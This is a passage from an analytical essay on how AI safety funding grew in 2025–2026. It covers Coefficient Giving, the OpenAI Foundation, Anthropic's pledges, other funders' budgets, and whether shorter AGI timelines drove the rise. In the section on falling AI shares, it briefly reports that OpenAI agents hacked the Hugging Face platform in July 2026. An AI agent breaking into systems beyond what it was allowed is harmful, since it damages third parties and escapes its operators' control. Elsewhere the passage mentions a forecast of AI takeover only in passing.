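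Coefficient has also made its grants larger and its decisions faster. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up.

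### Too few people to give the money away

In 2024, a shortage of staff and doubts about the available projects limited Coefficient's technical safety grants more than a lack of money did. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), chief executive Alexander Berger called that year's spending of roughly $50 million "too slow". He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants, and thought Coefficient had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Peter Favaloro, who took over these grants in late 2024, also described a shortage of grantmakers, but said a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

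In 2025, Favaloro's team published a detailed list of research it wanted to fund. Technical safety giving then rose from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger warned in the letter, dated March 2026, that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028, but within months Coefficient was on course to triple its AI giving.

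Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit on grantmaking. In spring 2026, it told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, possibly more than $100 million. When it hired one person fewer, that money usually went out a year later. Coefficient has roughly 70 people working on AI safety, so $1 billion a year comes to about $14 million per person.

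One reader doubted this shortage and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. They also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants a wider range of donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to reassess it. The new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

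The shortage is real, but it results partly from the kind of grants Coefficient prefers. Coefficient could probably spend faster by giving more to organisations it already trusts, though some of those grants would be weaker. If AGI is five years away, a year's delay uses up a fifth of the remaining time, which makes weaker grants easier to accept.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more assets than Coefficient but has spent very little of them. The foundation kept control of OpenAI and a stake of about 26 percent when the company restructured in October 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which showed $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost all of it OpenAI equity or rights to that equity.

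The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $25 billion with no deadline, and planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months by early December and paid out several hundred million.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02 percent |
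| Paid out in 2026, taking "several hundred million" as $300–500 million | $300–500 million | 0.2 to 0.3 percent |
| Approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6 percent |
| Promised, with no deadline | $25 billion | 15 percent |

The 2025 figure means little because the foundation received its fortune only two months before the year ended. But if it gave $1 billion a year from 2026, it would have given $6 billion by the end of 2031, the median date for AGI in the aggressive distribution. That $6 billion is less than 4 percent of what it owned at the end of 2025.

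US private foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be over $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply to it because it is technically a public charity, though Berger told Asterisk that he suspects it will eventually become a private foundation.

Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to AI safety, perhaps $250 million in 2026. The foundation lists three priorities: curing diseases, "AI resilience", and help for civil society. For example, its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits to explore uses of AI.

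A critic argued that the $1 billion plan contradicts OpenAI's own expectation that superintelligence is near. If the company simply keeps growing, the foundation's wealth will grow faster than it gives money away. If the company builds superintelligence, the foundation will be even richer, but its money may no longer matter. If the company crashes, the money will be gone. The critic concluded that the foundation should spend quickly in all three cases, and suggested giving away the full $25 billion within two years.

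One reader answered that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. The critic replied that if the foundation's money grew that fast, it could give away $20 billion a year and still keep most of its eventual fortune, which would be even harder to spend well.

Another reader thought a new foundation couldn't effectively direct much more than $1 billion in its first year. Coefficient had directed only about $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. This reader wanted the foundation to set public targets, such as giving 5 percent of its assets by 2028. Based on its 2025 assets, the foundation would have to almost triple its giving in each of the next two years to meet that target.

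The defence works better for the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety funding than for its giving as a whole. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion in seven months. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that letting GiveWell choose the grants kept Coefficient's own administrative work small. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same for health programmes, but safety research has no evaluator that could allocate billions of dollars so quickly.

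The charge of contradiction also assumes that the foundation's board shares the timelines of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a board member. The other members' views were mostly unknown when the critic wrote. Paul Christiano has since joined the board. He reportedly thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, so at least one more member has reason to want faster spending.

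### New money from Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their own. At that valuation, the company's pledge alone is worth $75 billion.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to hold these shares in a wholly owned company, which will be free to make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic says the money could be used to address AI's effect on jobs, and that much of its AI safety work will stay in-house. This money may therefore add little to independent safety research.

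Anthropic's employees may matter more as donors to AI safety. The company matched early employees' donations three to one, and about half of its staff take part in donation matching. Some employees have close ties to effective altruism, whose donors have long supported AI safety.

None of these pledges has a published schedule. The political theorist Rob Reich, debating Berger in Asterisk, said that even wealthy people have historically given away only 1 to 1.5 percent of their wealth a year. If Anthropic's fund spent at that rate and gave a tenth of the money to AI safety, the field would receive roughly $75 million to $110 million a year. If the fund instead spent 10 percent a year, as some people expect AI donors to do, the field would receive $750 million a year.

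Reich thinks donors who believe AGI is close should give quickly if they "have the courage of their convictions". But wealth advisers encourage them to use donor-advised funds, which bring an immediate tax benefit and have no minimum payout. Berger was less worried, because he believed such funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average. Reich replied that some accounts can pay out almost nothing even when the average is high. For AI safety, the important figure is how much leaves these accounts before AGI arrives, which pledges and account balances don't show.

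### The rest of the field

Other funders' plans vary widely. These rough estimates cover only AI safety and are based mostly on funders' public statements. They include some money twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
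| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, founded in 2026 | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

The total rises from about $490 million to almost $1.8 billion. Coefficient's giving is growing fast, but its share falls from about 71 to 56 percent, so the field depends on it a little less. The Longview figure is an estimate made by doubling its giving in the first half of the year, and could easily be wrong by $100 million.

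The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an exception. Its expected giving has hardly changed, even though Jaan Tallinn, the investor who finances it, is worried about AI and prioritizes measures such as speed limits and off-switches. However, Tallinn also supports Lightcone Commons, which takes over some of the same work.

### When AI shares fall

Much of this money depends on the value of the companies whose products it is meant to make safer. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies'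 valuations.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes future funding for global health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share of those assets that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to the cause. Coefficient thinks this funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. The same calculation works for AI safety. If each number is half what funders expect, the field will get an eighth of the money they expect.

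One of Chen's respondents suggested that if AI shares fell because AGI looked further off, AI safety would lose funding when its work was less urgent. But organisations that expanded in 2026 would still have to shrink, and slow projects would lose funding just when they had time to produce results.

AI shares could also fall while AGI remains close. Competition might destroy the leading companies' profits without slowing research, or higher interest rates might reduce the value of all fast-growing companies. A safety funder would then have little money when it needed it most. Funders can prepare by holding other assets. They can also make multi-year grants, like those to Redwood and Epoch AI, and set the cash aside at the start.

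Coefficient Giving is spending more now partly because it expects other donors to take over, and a crash would also remove that reason. Coefficient warns that the new donors' money may never arrive. Organisations that grew to absorb that money could then lose both Coefficient's increased funding and the new donors.

### Did shorter timelines cause the rise?

Timelines shortened while funders grew richer and found more projects to support, so funding totals alone can't show which of these changes mattered most, but a few comparisons help.

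The easiest explanation to test is that Good Ventures had more money to give. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) says that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023. If AI spending had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from $168 million in 2024 to about $250 million. Actual commitments were $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Good Ventures may have become much richer during 2026, but at a constant spending rate its wealth would have had to grow sixfold to explain the whole rise.

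Good Ventures also wanted to spend faster for reasons unrelated to AGI. Its founders have long intended to give away their money in their lifetimes, and Tuna writes in a piece for Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching the rate of giving this requires.

Growth in Coefficient's other programmes shows how much its AI giving might have grown without reasons specific to AI. In 2024, Coefficient gave about $670 million, including about $500 million to causes other than AI. In 2026, GiveWell's programmes and biosecurity alone account for at least $1.15 billion, 2.3 times the 2024 figure for all non-AI causes. If AI giving had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from about $170 million to about $390 million. The remaining $600 million or more in AI commitments needs another explanation, such as shorter timelines or better projects.

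This comparison probably understates the effect of timelines, because AI affects the other programmes too. The biosecurity programme has grown fivefold, and AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Coefficient Giving also lists AI progress second among its reasons for spending faster on global health, after expected future funding and ahead of Good Ventures' preference. If transformative AI goes well, the world may become rich enough that global health needs less charity, so donations would do more good before then.

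Metaculus's median AGI date moved later by three years during much of 2025, yet Coefficient's AI commitments doubled that year. Technical safety research accounts for $111 million of the $183 million increase, and Coefficient attributes that growth mainly to better research opportunities and faster approvals. Some of the 2025 increase could be a delayed response to earlier forecasts, since Metaculus's median date had moved earlier by ten years between late 2022 and early 2025.

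The case that timelines affected funding is stronger for 2026. Between Berger's cautious letter in March and the autumn, AGI forecasts moved earlier and Coefficient's AI budget far exceeded what he had suggested. But Coefficient's expectations of future funding also rose sharply in those months. Shorter timelines probably explain much of why its AI grants grew more than its other programmes, but better AI models have also made safety research more productive, and nobody outside Coefficient can separate the two effects.

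Neither Coefficient nor the OpenAI Foundation appears to have published a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive together with a rule for setting its budget from it. In 2016 Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, whom Berger quotes, gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there, gave a full distribution with a median of around 2050. Neither forecast came with a spending rate. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health work, currently have different timelines, according to Coefficient Giving.

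Coefficient publishes a standard for its global health grants, which it lowered in 2026. Each dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000, instead of $2,000, to someone earning $50,000 a year. Its explanation of the AI expansion includes neither a comparable figure nor Good Ventures' total assets, so donors can't compare Coefficient's spending rate with the optimal rates in Cook and Corlouer's model. If Coefficient published a table of its planned AI spending for early, middle and late AGI arrival, donors could make that comparison and see which news would change the plan.

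If AI shares fell without a matching delay in AGI forecasts, Coefficient's response would help show how much its AI spending depends on timelines and how much on wealth. If it kept its AI budget near $1 billion while cutting other programmes, short timelines would be the likely reason. If it cut all programmes equally, wealth would seem to matter more than its stated reasons suggest.
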